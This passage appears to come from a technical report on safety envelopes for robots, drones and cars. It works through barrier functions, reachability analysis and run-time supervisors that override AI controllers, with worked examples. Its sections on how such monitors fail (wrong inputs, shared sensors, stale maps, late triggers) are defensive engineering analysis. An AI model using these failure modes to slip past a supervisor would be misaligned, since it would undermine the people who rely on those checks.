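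The widths follow from the same physics as a robot's braking distance. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation authority, adds position errors, the distance flown during the reaction time, and the distance needed to stop. A multirotor brakes by tilting backwards. At a tilt angle of φ, it decelerates at g × tan φ, where g is 9.81 m/s², so from a speed of v it stops in a distance of v²/(2g tan φ).

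In this example, a drone flies at 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 s and a tilt of 30°. The top of the contingency volume is 100 m above the ground. The position errors are 3 m for satellite navigation, 3 m for holding position and 1 m for the map.

| Part | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Position errors | 3 + 3 + 1 | 7 m |
| Reaction | 15 × 1 | 15 m |
| Braking | 15² / (2 × 9.81 × tan 30°) | 20 m |
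| **Contingency volume** | | **42 m** |
| Fall with motors off | 15 × √(2 × 100 / 9.81) | 68 m |
| **Total margin** | | **110 m** |

The 68 m buffer assumes that the motors stop exactly at the boundary. If detecting the breach and cutting the power takes a second, the drone flies another 15 m before the motors stop. Strong wind can also carry it farther.

A parachute reduces the force of the impact but needs a wider buffer. The *Volume planner instructions* from dipul, Germany's federal drone platform, list the parachute's opening time, the descent rate and the wind speed among the inputs. If the parachute opens in 1 s and the drone then sinks at 5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind, it drifts about 160 m during a 20 s descent. With the 15 m flown before the parachute opens, the buffer grows from 68 m to about 175 m. A winged drone may also glide a long way with its motor off, so cutting the power does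 not reliably keep it within a small buffer.

The required strength of containment depends on the drone, the risk of the operation, the population density of the adjacent area and any large outdoor gatherings nearby. EASA grades each measure on how well it reduces risk and on how good the evidence for it is, and the overall grade is the lower of the two. An excellent motor cut-off supported only by the operator's declaration therefore gets a low grade. For high-grade containment, the operator should use a drone whose containment EASA itself has verified.

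Even a well-tested cut-off can fail if it relies on incorrect information. If a satellite navigation error puts the autopilot's position estimate off by 200 m, a boundary check that uses the same signal will not detect the resulting breach. An independent position sensor, or an observer with a separate radio link to the cut-off, would be more dependable.

### A fallback for every state

A robot halfway up a staircase may have nowhere to sit, and a car in a narrow tunnel has no verge to pull onto. A fallback is useful only if the machine can reach it from its current state. Designers therefore have to restrict normal operation as well, for example by keeping the robot off stairs when people are below it. Engineers who have a good model of the machine can calculate the states from which it can reach a fallback.

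The fallback must also still work after the fault that triggered it. Storing enough energy is often easy. A 2 s crouch that draws 1 kW uses 2 kJ, less than a twentieth of the energy in a typical phone battery. Separating the reserve from the main supply is harder, because the failure of a shared fuse, cable or motor controller could disable both. The two contactors have the same shared-cause problem, but here the backup must keep the power on.

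Testing the fallback only from ordinary driving would miss cases like the one in San Francisco. A car could pass a pull-over test on a clear road and an emergency-stop test after a frontal collision, yet still perform the wrong manoeuvre when a person is lying too low for its lidar. After the crash, Cruise searched its driving records and ran simulations for about three weeks to find out when the error could recur. Developers can run such searches before deployment, starting from faults and collisions as well as normal driving, but they cannot try every combination, so fallbacks that need little information have an advantage. Once the Cruise car had stopped, it could have stayed where it was without having to identify its lane or which side of it had hit the pedestrian.

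## How safe states and actions are calculated

A fallback only works if it begins early enough. A robot moving at 2.0 m/s towards a wall 60 cm away will hit it if it needs a metre to stop, so its state is already unsafe even though it is still clear of the wall. A state is safe only if some available action keeps every later state safe too.

Control engineers call a set of states forward invariant if a machine that starts inside it stays inside. To build a safety envelope on this idea, they have to find such a set and work out which actions keep the machine in it.

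### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a fixed obstacle d metres away, at speed v. Its brakes can slow it at a rate a, and it must stop at least d_min from the obstacle. If it brakes fully from now on, it travels another v²/(2a), so the margin left over is:

h = d − v²/(2a) − d_min

Full braking will stop the robot before it gets too close if h is zero or more, but not if h is negative.

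A control barrier function is a margin of this kind that engineers use to limit the machine's next action. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard condition. In its simplest form, the margin may shrink no faster than a fixed multiple, α, of what is left:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

In the worst case, the margin h then decays exponentially as h(0) × e^(−αt) and never falls below zero. With α = 1 per second and an initial margin of 1.5 m, at least 7 cm remains after three seconds.

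The condition becomes a limit on acceleration, u, in two steps. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the braking distance v²/(2a) changes at the rate vu/a, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

Suppose a robot is 3 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s², and d_min is 0.5 m. Its braking distance is 1 m, so h is 1.5 m. With α = 1, u may be at most 2 × (1.5/2 − 1) = −0.5 m/s², so the robot must already be slowing at 0.5 m/s² or more. The table gives the limit on u at other distances for the same speed.

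| Distance | Margin h | Limit on u, α = 1 | Limit on u, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 3.0 m | +1.0 m/s² | +28 m/s² |
| 3.5 m | 2.0 m | 0 | +18 m/s² |
| 3.0 m | 1.5 m | −0.5 m/s² | +13 m/s² |
| 2.0 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² | +3 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |

A small α makes the robot slow early and gently, while a large α doesn't restrict it until the last moment and then makes it brake hard. At h = 0 both limits equal the full strength of the brakes, so the robot always has a permitted action.

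The limit does not depend on where the proposed action comes from. When the limit is −0.5 m/s², a filter replaces an AI model's proposed acceleration of 0.3 m/s² with −0.5 m/s², but leaves a proposed −1.0 m/s² unchanged. For a machine with many motors, Ames and colleagues choose the permitted command closest to the proposed one, which a computer can find quickly with a standard optimisation method.

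Finding h is the hard part. The plain distance, d − d_min, would not work because its rate of change depends only on the current speed, which a robot with momentum cannot change instantly. Ames and colleagues give a general method for machines with limited brakes or motors. The engineer picks an evading manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and uses as h the smallest clearance the machine would have while carrying it out. For the robot and the wall, full braking gives exactly the same formula for h.

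A barrier based on only one manoeuvre can be too cautious. For example, a robot travelling at 2 m/s, 1.2 m from a narrow post, cannot brake in time to keep its half-metre margin, but it might be able to steer round the post. A barrier based only on braking would still classify that state as unsafe.

### The same robot with half the braking

The guarantee holds only if the robot can brake as hard as the formula assumes. Suppose worn brakes or an oily floor reduce its maximum deceleration from 2 to 1 m/s². The robot reaches h = 0 at 2 m/s, 1.5 m from the wall, and brakes fully. It needs 2 m to stop, so it hits the wall at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1.5) = 1 m/s. This happens even if the AI model behaves perfectly from that point on and the filter's arithmetic is correct, because the filter used the wrong value of a.

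The calculation depends on certified hardware because a has to be the worst result from the platform's stopping tests. With a = 1 m/s², h reaches zero 2.5 m from the wall instead of 1.5 m, and the limit at 3 m tightens from −0.5 to −0.75 m/s².

Early braking gives some protection against a wrong value. If the robot with weak brakes follows the α = 1 limit from 3 m, it is already slow enough when it needs full braking to stay half a metre from the wall. With α = 10, it hits the wall at almost 0.9 m/s. But a low α does not help if the obstacle first comes into view at 1.5 m, for example from behind a stack of pallets.

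The other inputs matter just as much. The formula above leaves out the delay before the brakes engage. Barak Or's *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) includes it in a check for a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. With a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m of clearance. If an outdated map gives the clearance as 1.5 m when it is really 0.8 m, the check passes and the robot drives on. He notes that a barrier function does not test whether the state estimate is valid.

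Small disturbances are easier to handle. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under a disturbance the machine stays within a set slightly larger than the intended one. Suppose wind pushes a hovering drone towards a wall at 0.1 m/s and α is 1 per second. The drone settles at most 10 cm closer to the wall than d_min, because there the filter makes it back away as fast as the wind pushes it. The engineer can compensate by adding 10 cm to d_min.

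### Reachability analysis

The best action is much less obvious for a drone in gusty wind or two aircraft on crossing paths than it was for the robot and the wall. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, named after the type of equation it solves, handles these cases by working backwards from failure. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), uses the example of two aircraft, where failure means being less than five miles apart. The analysis finds every earlier state from which one aircraft could force such a failure, whatever the other did.

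Bansal and colleagues describe this as a game between two players. One controls the machine and tries to avoid failure, while the other controls the disturbance, such as wind, and tries to cause it. The disturbance player may see the controller's move before choosing its own. A guarantee has to cover the worst possible gust for whatever the drone does, so the game allows this even though real wind does not respond to a drone's commands.

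The analysis gives each state a value, V, which is the smallest margin the machine will ever have from there if both players do their best. If V is negative, the worst disturbance leads to failure even with the best control. Without a disturbance, and with time divided into short steps, *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the rule as:

V(now) = min{margin now, highest V reachable in the next step}

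A computer can set V to the present margin in every state, then apply the rule repeatedly. A state with a large present margin still gets a low value if every state that can follow it has a low value, so low values spread backwards from the obstacle. To account for a disturbance, the computer takes the worst outcome for each action before choosing the best action.

In the example of the robot and the wall, the disturbance can be the uncertain braking. If braking may be anywhere from 1 to 2 m/s², the worst case is a constant 1 m/s², and the unsafe region for a robot at 2 m/s extends 2.5 m from the wall. The guarantee no longer applies if an oil spill cuts braking to 0.8 m/s², because the analysis didn't cover braking that weak.

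The drawback of this method is the amount of computation it requires. The computer stores V on a grid that covers every combination of values of the state variables, so with 100 grid points per variable, each extra variable makes the grid 100 times larger.

| Machine | State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Robot approaching a wall | 2: distance and speed | 10⁴ |
| Simple car at constant speed | 3: position (two) and heading | 10⁶ |
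| Drone near hover | 10 | 10²⁰ |
| Seven-joint arm | 14: the angle and speed of each joint | 10²⁸ |

At four bytes per point, the drone's grid would take 400 million terabytes. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Faster computers have raised that limit only slightly, because each added variable multiplies the work. The calculation is even harder for machines that switch between modes. In the algorithm from *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), the work also grows with the square of the number of modes.

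Engineers get around this by splitting the problem into smaller ones. Near hover, a drone's forward, sideways and vertical motions hardly affect one another, so its ten variables separate into groups of four, four and two. The three grids together need about 200 million points, which an ordinary computer can store. If the groups affect one another, the engineer can treat the variables from other groups as disturbances. The result is still as safe, but more cautious than necessary.

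Bansal and colleagues also describe FaSTrack, a method that plans a path with a simple model of the machine. A reachability calculation done in advance gives the farthest the real machine could stray from such a path, and the planner keeps the path at least that far from obstacles.

### Following distances for cars

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot pass a true worst-case test because, whatever it does, the cars on either side could swerve into it at any moment. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, conclude that absolute safety would require staying in the car park. They propose the weaker goal that a driverless car should never cause a crash and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

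Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It covers hitting a car from behind, reckless cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility, and it requires a car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum gap is:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

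- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a_acc is the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
- a_min is the braking that the rear car can be sure of achieving.
- a_max is the hardest braking it assumes for the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

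Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerating at up to 0.3 g until then, where g is 9.81 m/s². It then brakes at 0.6 g or more, while the front car may brake at up to 1.0 g. The safe gap is 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 m, about 10 m less than the two-second rule gives at this speed.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond properly, which means braking at a_min or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves with a theorem prover that a car that does this never hits the one in front, if the assumptions hold. It also derives monitors that detect when a simulated car no longer matches the model used in the proof.

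### Too cautious or too easily broken

The usual objection is that the assumptions are either too cautious for real traffic or too easy to violate. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) makes this case in detail and calculates the gaps between two cars at 25 m/s under different braking assumptions. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed Weast.

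| Rear car's guaranteed braking | Front car's hardest braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 0.7 g | 26.9 m |
| 0.6 g | 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.6 g | No upper limit | 72.4 m |
| 0.05 g, on ice | 1.0 g | 695.3 m |

With no upper limit on the front car's braking, the rear car has to assume the front car could stop instantly. The 72 m gap is so long that other drivers would keep moving into it, and people would not accept a 695 m gap on a summer day because some road might be icy.

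Shorter gaps carry a different risk. If the rear car follows at 26.9 m and the front car brakes at 1.0 g instead of 0.7 g, the rear car can hit it at about 46 km/h despite following the rule exactly. Better tyres, a collision with a fallen boulder or a patch of ice under only one of the cars could cause such a mismatch in braking.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses some collisions. It compares only the cars' stopping points, but a rear car with much better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. If the front car brakes at 0.3 g and the rear car at 0.6 g, the formula allows a following distance of zero, but the rear car needs 2.2 m. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder, and the extended formula covers both cases.

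Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the main objection, arguing that driving would be impossible without assumptions about other drivers and that regulators should set the assumed values openly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) accepts that drivers will not always follow the rules, but considers RSS useful for identifying who was responsible for a crash.

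Koopman and colleagues propose a more practical remedy, which is to divide the operational design domain into small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway" and "bridge near freezing", each with its own braking values. The proof then holds within each region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right region. The car can switch to more cautious values before it reaches the bridge.

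This works well for conditions the car can observe, such as the weather and its own brakes, but less well for the front car's brakes, which the rear car cannot test. A regulator can decide that 0.8 g is a reasonable assumption for the front car's maximum braking. If the front car brakes harder than that, a court can blame its driver, but the rear car can still crash. RSS is therefore more convincing as a rule about responsibility than as a guarantee against injury.

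It is still used to calculate how a design change affects the required gap. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that run some of their computing on remote machines. In the 40.5 m example, every extra 0.1 s of network delay would add about 4 m to the gap.

### Barrier functions for AI-driven arms

A robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model has too many state variables for a reachability grid, and its surroundings change from task to task. Two recent projects calculate a barrier function from camera and depth data while the arm works, without retraining the model.

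*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to identify the object that the robot's arm is most likely to hit. The software then locates the object and fits one ellipsoid around it and another around the arm's gripper. The barrier function is the distance between the two ellipsoids. The proof that they never touch assumes that the system has picked the right object and that the ellipsoid fully encloses it. But the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre to remove stray measurements, which could leave the end of a saucepan's handle outside the ellipsoid.

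*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney et al., 2026) covers the whole arm and every obstacle that the sensors detect. The method divides the workspace into small cubes, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation in the free space between them. The solution is like the height of a rubber sheet pinned to zero at every obstacle and pushed up everywhere else. It serves as h, and the filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and on whatever it is holding.

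The calculation is fast because the grid covers three dimensions of space instead of the arm's 14 state variables. For a workspace 2.4 m across, the calculation takes 262 ms on a uniform grid of 1 cm cubes, which is too slow for a moving hand. Using 3 cm cubes overall and 1 cm cubes only around the task reduces this to 8.5 ms. On the physical robot, the system updates h 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 4 cm between updates.

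To keep the calculation this fast, the barrier function treats the arm as if it reached each commanded speed at once, so it has no term for stopping distance, such as v²/(2a). The guarantee therefore holds only if the motors follow the commands closely enough, which again depends on the platform.

In simulation, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1% to 91.2%. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the cameras never captured, objects that slipped in the gripper, and simulated contacts that threw the arm off its commanded motion. Each of these violates an assumption of the proof, so the collisions do not contradict it.

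### When the safe set is learned

It is hard to write an equation for some hazards, such as how close a robot is to spilling an open bag, so researchers train neural networks to estimate them from camera images. One network, called a world model, compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the list will change after an action. A classifier then learns from labelled images which latent states are failures, and another network learns the reachability value V by trial and error inside the world model. *AnySafe* (2025) describes the resulting filter as a value function that measures closeness to unavoidable failure and a policy that steers away from it.

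Such filters can handle tasks that the older methods cannot. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot arm without a filter always lifted the bag and spilled it. A filter that switched to a safe action near the boundary prevented most of the lifting but barely let the bag move. A learned barrier function removed only the dangerous part of the command, so the arm slid the bag along the table. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the same approach to a walking robot, using camera images and measurements of the robot's body position.

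With a neural network, engineers no longer know which way the errors go. The network may make the safe set too small in one place and too large in another, whereas treating a missing variable as a disturbance can only make it too small. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that a network trained on many obstacle layouts can silently label dangerous states as safe when the layout is rare. They propose a design that pushes the remaining error to the cautious side. It also limits the calculation to nearby obstacles, since their formulation guarantees that those beyond a known distance cannot change the result.

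A learned filter also cannot use information that the world model has discarded. If a full cup and an empty one produce the same latent state, the filter must either let the robot tip both, which spills the full one, or stop it from tipping either. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much unnecessary caution this causes and notes that the filter may still accept an action that leads to failure.

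Raising the value of V at which the filter intervenes adds caution, but the filter still misses any state that the network overrates by more than that amount. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines a learned filter with a statistical method that adjusts itself as errors appear. Methods of this kind can limit how often a filter is wrong over a long period, but they cannot show that it is right at a particular moment, such as when a person is in front of the robot.

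Mistakes are also harder to trace, because when a network rates a state as safer than it is, an inspector has no single number to check, such as the braking rate a. The danger is greatest when learned software can relax another safeguard, as when NVIDIA's cameras mute a forklift's scanners, so a learned filter should only add restrictions. An arm could use one to avoid spilling the bag, while a barrier function based on measured distances keeps the arm away from people and takes priority if the two conflict.

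## Supervisors that override the AI model during operation

A robot with a correctly calculated safe set can still hit someone if nothing enforces that set. A safety supervisor enforces it by vetting the AI model's commands. Control engineers developed the basic design in the 1990s for controllers that were too complicated to analyse fully.

### A complicated controller and a simple one

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the design to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, who called it the Simplex architecture. The machine has a high-performance controller that nobody can show is safe and a simpler, lower-performance one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and the simpler one takes over while it can still keep the machine safe. Lui Sha described this approach in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity".

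ASTM International turned the idea into a standard for drones, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which calls the method run-time assurance. It divides the system into five parts:

- The complex function is the unassured controller, such as a neural network.
- The input manager checks sensor data before the other safety parts use it.
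- The safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- The switch passes on commands from whichever controller the monitor has selected.
- The recovery function is the assured backup.

Aviation authorities normally want evidence about each piece of software before it flies. Developers cannot produce that evidence for a large neural network, so under F3269 they provide it for the other four parts instead. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 revision, explain that these parts need the level of assurance that the network's job would otherwise require. If a failed autopilot could bring down the aircraft, the monitor, switch and backup must meet the strictest level. Developers can then update the network after certification with much less repeated work. ASTM advises against using the method to make up for a badly designed complex function.

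### One control cycle

Take the robot from the braking example, which travels at 2.0 m/s towards a wall, can brake at 2 m/s² and must stop at least 0.5 m away. Suppose its monitor runs 20 times a second. Each cycle then has four steps:

1. The AI model proposes an acceleration, and the backup prepares its own command, full braking, so that it is ready if needed.
2. The input manager discards impossible readings. A wall that was 3 m ahead cannot be 6 m ahead a twentieth of a second later.
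3. The monitor compares the robot's distance and speed with a trigger threshold.
4. The switch sends exactly one of the two commands to the motors.

The trigger threshold is different from the limit that the system protects, which ASTM calls the predefined bound. Here the bound is 0.5 m from the wall, and a robot that crosses it has suffered a failure of the whole safety system. The threshold has to be farther out, because the backup needs time to work. These delays are illustrative:

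| Source of delay | Time |
|---|---|
| Age of the distance reading | 0.05 s |
| Wait for the next check | 0.05 s |
| Checking and switching | 0.02 s |
| Brakes building up to full force | 0.13 s |
| **Total** | **0.25 s** |

With no delay, the monitor could intervene when the robot was 1.5 m from the wall, since the robot needs 1.0 m to brake and would stop with a 0.5 m margin. In the worst case, however, the AI model has just commanded the robot to accelerate. If the robot accelerates at 1 m/s² throughout the 0.25 s delay, it covers 0.53 m, reaches 2.25 m/s and then needs 1.27 m to stop. To keep the same margin, the monitor must therefore intervene at 2.3 m from the wall.

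ASTM lets the monitor return control once the complex function's behaviour is acceptable again, but returning it too quickly can make the robot start and stop repeatedly. Suppose the robot has stopped in front of a wall and the AI model is still commanding it to drive forward. If the monitor hands back control at once, the robot lurches towards the wall, brakes, and then does the same again. ASTM calls this chattering and tells designers to prevent it. A stricter condition for return helps, as it does at the edge of an operational design domain. For example, the monitor could require the model to propose only safe commands for a full second. The condition also has to establish that moving is safe. In one of Negri's unsafe control actions, the robot moves off because the model's confidence has recovered, although a person is still close by.

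### Switching, correcting and slowing down

A switch to full braking throws away everything the AI model proposed. There are gentler responses, but they ask more of the supervisor.

| Response | What the robot does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a backup | Carries out one fixed manoeuvre, such as braking | Engineers can analyse the manoeuvre in advance | Interrupts the task, and the manoeuvre may not suit the situation |
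| Minimal correction | Follows the permitted command closest to the proposed one | The task can usually continue | The supervisor has to calculate which commands are safe |
| Graduated slowing | Reduces speed as the risk rises | Costs little time and shortens the braking distance | The supervisor has to estimate the risk early |

Barrier-function filters replace an unsafe command with the closest safe one. This works only if, as Or points out, the action, the state and the limits are in a form that the filter can evaluate. A filter can evaluate distance and acceleration, but not an instruction such as "handle the glass carefully". Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, add that the closest safe command may be a poor one for the task. If the model tells a robot to drive straight at a post, the filter may make it creep up to the post and stop, when going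 round would have finished the job. The search for a safe command can also become too slow when many limits apply at once.

Negri prefers a graduated response and proposes a supervisor that can change the robot's operating mode, reduce its speed or trigger an emergency stop. The supervisor uses a predictive model of the robot to judge the risk ahead. Slowing down delays the robot much less than stopping. If a robot brakes at 2 m/s² and accelerates at 1 m/s², it loses about 0.4 s when it slows from 2.0 to 1.0 m/s and speeds up again. It loses 1.5 s when it stops fully and restarts, plus any time it stands still.

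A designer can combine all of these responses, with full braking as a backup to the gentler ones. The braking threshold must then be safe even if the system has not slowed beforehand. Otherwise, the risk estimate that triggers the slowing also becomes a safety function.

### FEARL: a small network that has the last word

In FEARL, Corsi and colleagues' own design, a large AI model called the controller interprets the camera images and the instruction but never commands the robot directly. It passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a much smaller network called the safety module. The safety module combines these numbers with readings from simple sensors, such as lidar distances, and chooses the action.

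The safety module, with only two layers of 32 units, is small enough for verification software to analyse, unlike the large model, which in one version is a vision-language-action model with about 256 million parameters. The engineers write rules in terms of the simple sensors. For an indoor robot with 11 lidar rays spread over the half-circle in front of it, the rules forbid driving forward when a group of neighbouring rays measures less than 0.2 m, and forbid turning towards an obstacle at the side.

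The software then divides all possible inputs into boxes and looks for those in which the safety module never breaks a rule, whatever message the controller sends. It can cover every message because each number in a message has a fixed range. In a certified box, the robot therefore obeys the rules even if the large model has hallucinated a clear path.

The certification method is statistical and can be wrong. In simulation, the target was for at most 0.5% of the certified volume to be wrongly certified, with 99.99% confidence. The method also leaves some inputs uncertified, so for those a conventional shield checks each action as the robot runs and replaces any that break a rule.

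| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

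Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small. That is fair for three of the tasks but not for the vision-language-action model, where the shield reduced successful runs by about 12 in every 100 while preventing fewer than three collisions. It overrode only 1.13% of steps, so a low override rate does not guarantee a small loss of performance.

They also tested a version of the indoor task on a real wheeled robot, Hello Robot's Stretch 2, in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 m, without retraining. With the shield on, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 episodes (61.1%) and never collided. With the shield off, it succeeded equally often but collided in five of 18 (27.8%). The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, about seven times the highest rate in simulation.

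This is encouraging evidence for the design, but 18 runs are far too few to establish a low collision rate. As written, each rule also applies only when all the rays in a group of two or three measure less than 0.2 m. Neighbouring rays are about 6 cm apart at that distance, so a thin chair leg might block only one of them and trigger no rule. The software also records 3 m of clear space when a lidar ray returns no valid reading, which can happen with surfaces such as glass. A cautious design would treat a missing reading as an obstacle, just as the safety scanner described earlier stops the robot when a cable is cut.

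The short distances work partly because the robot is slow, with a top speed of about 0.25 m/s in simulation.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter jets

The US Air Force has used this kind of supervisor since 2014, though it oversees human pilots rather than an AI model. ASTM includes ground collision avoidance as a worked example and treats the pilot as the unassured function, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

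The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. It begins a recovery when the predicted path touches the terrain profile (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). The aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g (Lockheed Martin, *Auto GCAS*). The pilot can override this manoeuvre.

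Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, so a supervisor that took over during ordinary dives would disrupt their work and give them a reason to turn it off. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, gives the design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The system therefore acts at the last moment, which makes delay dangerous. An aircraft diving at 45° at 250 m/s loses about 450 m of height during a 5 g pull-up, plus about 180 m for every second of delay.

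Pilots were wary of the system at first. Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, says in *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) that many who resisted it now accept it and ask when their own aircraft will get it. This suggests that nuisance activations are rare, but a measured rate would be much stronger evidence.

Lockheed Martin appears to have published the highest count, crediting the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center also counts three incidents involving single-seat F-22s as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one of them, over Alaska in 2020. The total is therefore 14 people by Lockheed Martin's definition or 16 by the Safety Center's. In November 2022, the Air Force put the total at 15, counting one fewer F-16.

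Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, states in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Confirming this developer's estimate would require counting both the crashes the system prevented and those it failed to prevent.

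Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a robot's supervisor. The ground stays still, surveyors have mapped it, and the sky above is nearly always empty, so pulling up is almost always safe. In a warehouse, people move about and no direction is reliably clear. The Air Force's experience is good evidence that a simple supervisor can rescue a capable but fallible controller, but little evidence of how well a robot can detect people.

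### When the supervisor has the wrong picture

A supervisor that uses the same sensors as the AI model can make the same mistakes. Negri's proposed design monitors the robot for unfamiliar images, failing sensors and gradual loss of accuracy, but the robot still depends on the AI perception software to detect people. An input manager cannot fully solve this problem. It can reject an impossible reading, such as a distance of −4 m, but it would accept a false reading of "no person ahead" because that is a normal value.

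Designers' main solution is to give the supervisor its own sensors. In FEARL's physical trial, a position tracker unexpectedly reported the wrong location for the robot. The robot lost track of its position relative to its goal but kept avoiding obstacles, because the shield used only the lidar. ASTM also lets designers combine several monitors that use different methods and inputs. For a warehouse robot, one of these could be a certified laser scanner, but the robot would then stop for boxes as well as people.

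Separate sensors do not help if the supervisor relies on an outdated map. A stored terrain map, for example, would not include a mast put up after the survey. Under Or's approach, the supervisor approves an action only if it is safe in every state that the evidence allows. His warehouse robot needs 0.95 m of clearance. If its map shows 1.5 m but could be wrong by 0.7 m, the supervisor has to assume 0.8 m and block the movement. This works only if someone has estimated the error correctly. Zheng and colleagues would therefore also have the robot monitor its own assumptions. It could, for instance, slow down whenever the lidar and the map disagree.

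### Acting too late or too often

A threshold that triggered recovery early enough during testing can trigger it too late if delays grow. In Negri's scenario of a fleet that outgrows its design, the delay rises by 158 ms, so a robot at 2.0 m/s travels another 32 cm before it starts to brake. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and the input manager has to report how old its data are. The monitor can use the data's age to move the threshold outwards as delays grow. ASTM warns that these moving thresholds may be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

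Wider margins cause more needless interventions. A monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, a robot makes a needless stop about every 14 hours, and a zone with 40 robots has about three an hour. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate in the specification. Designers could also require two alarms in a row, which would remove nearly all false alarms caused by random noise. But waiting for the second alarm adds 0.05 s, during which the robot travels 10 cm, and it doesn't prevent false alarms from a sensor that is continuously wrong.

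The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that an automatic override can kill people when bad data makes it intervene needlessly. A flight-control function called MCAS, which was meant to adjust the aircraft's handling and was not a run-time assurance system, could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor for the angle of the airflow. False readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors.

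### A backup that makes things worse

Some backup actions are poor choices for certain machines or situations, such as braking a car on a railway crossing or cutting power to a two-legged robot. ASTM addresses this with the concept of coverage. The designer works out the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, and those in which at least one backup can keep the machine safe. The system may operate only where the two overlap. If a robot's brakes cannot hold it on a steep ramp, the ramp is outside the coverage even if the monitor works perfectly there. Nagarajan and colleagues let designers either close such a gap with a new monitor or backup, or forbid operation in it.

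If the German cargo drone ALAADy crosses its permitted boundary, the supervisor ends the flight. This drastic backup is acceptable because the planned route passes over unpopulated land, but over a town it could kill someone.

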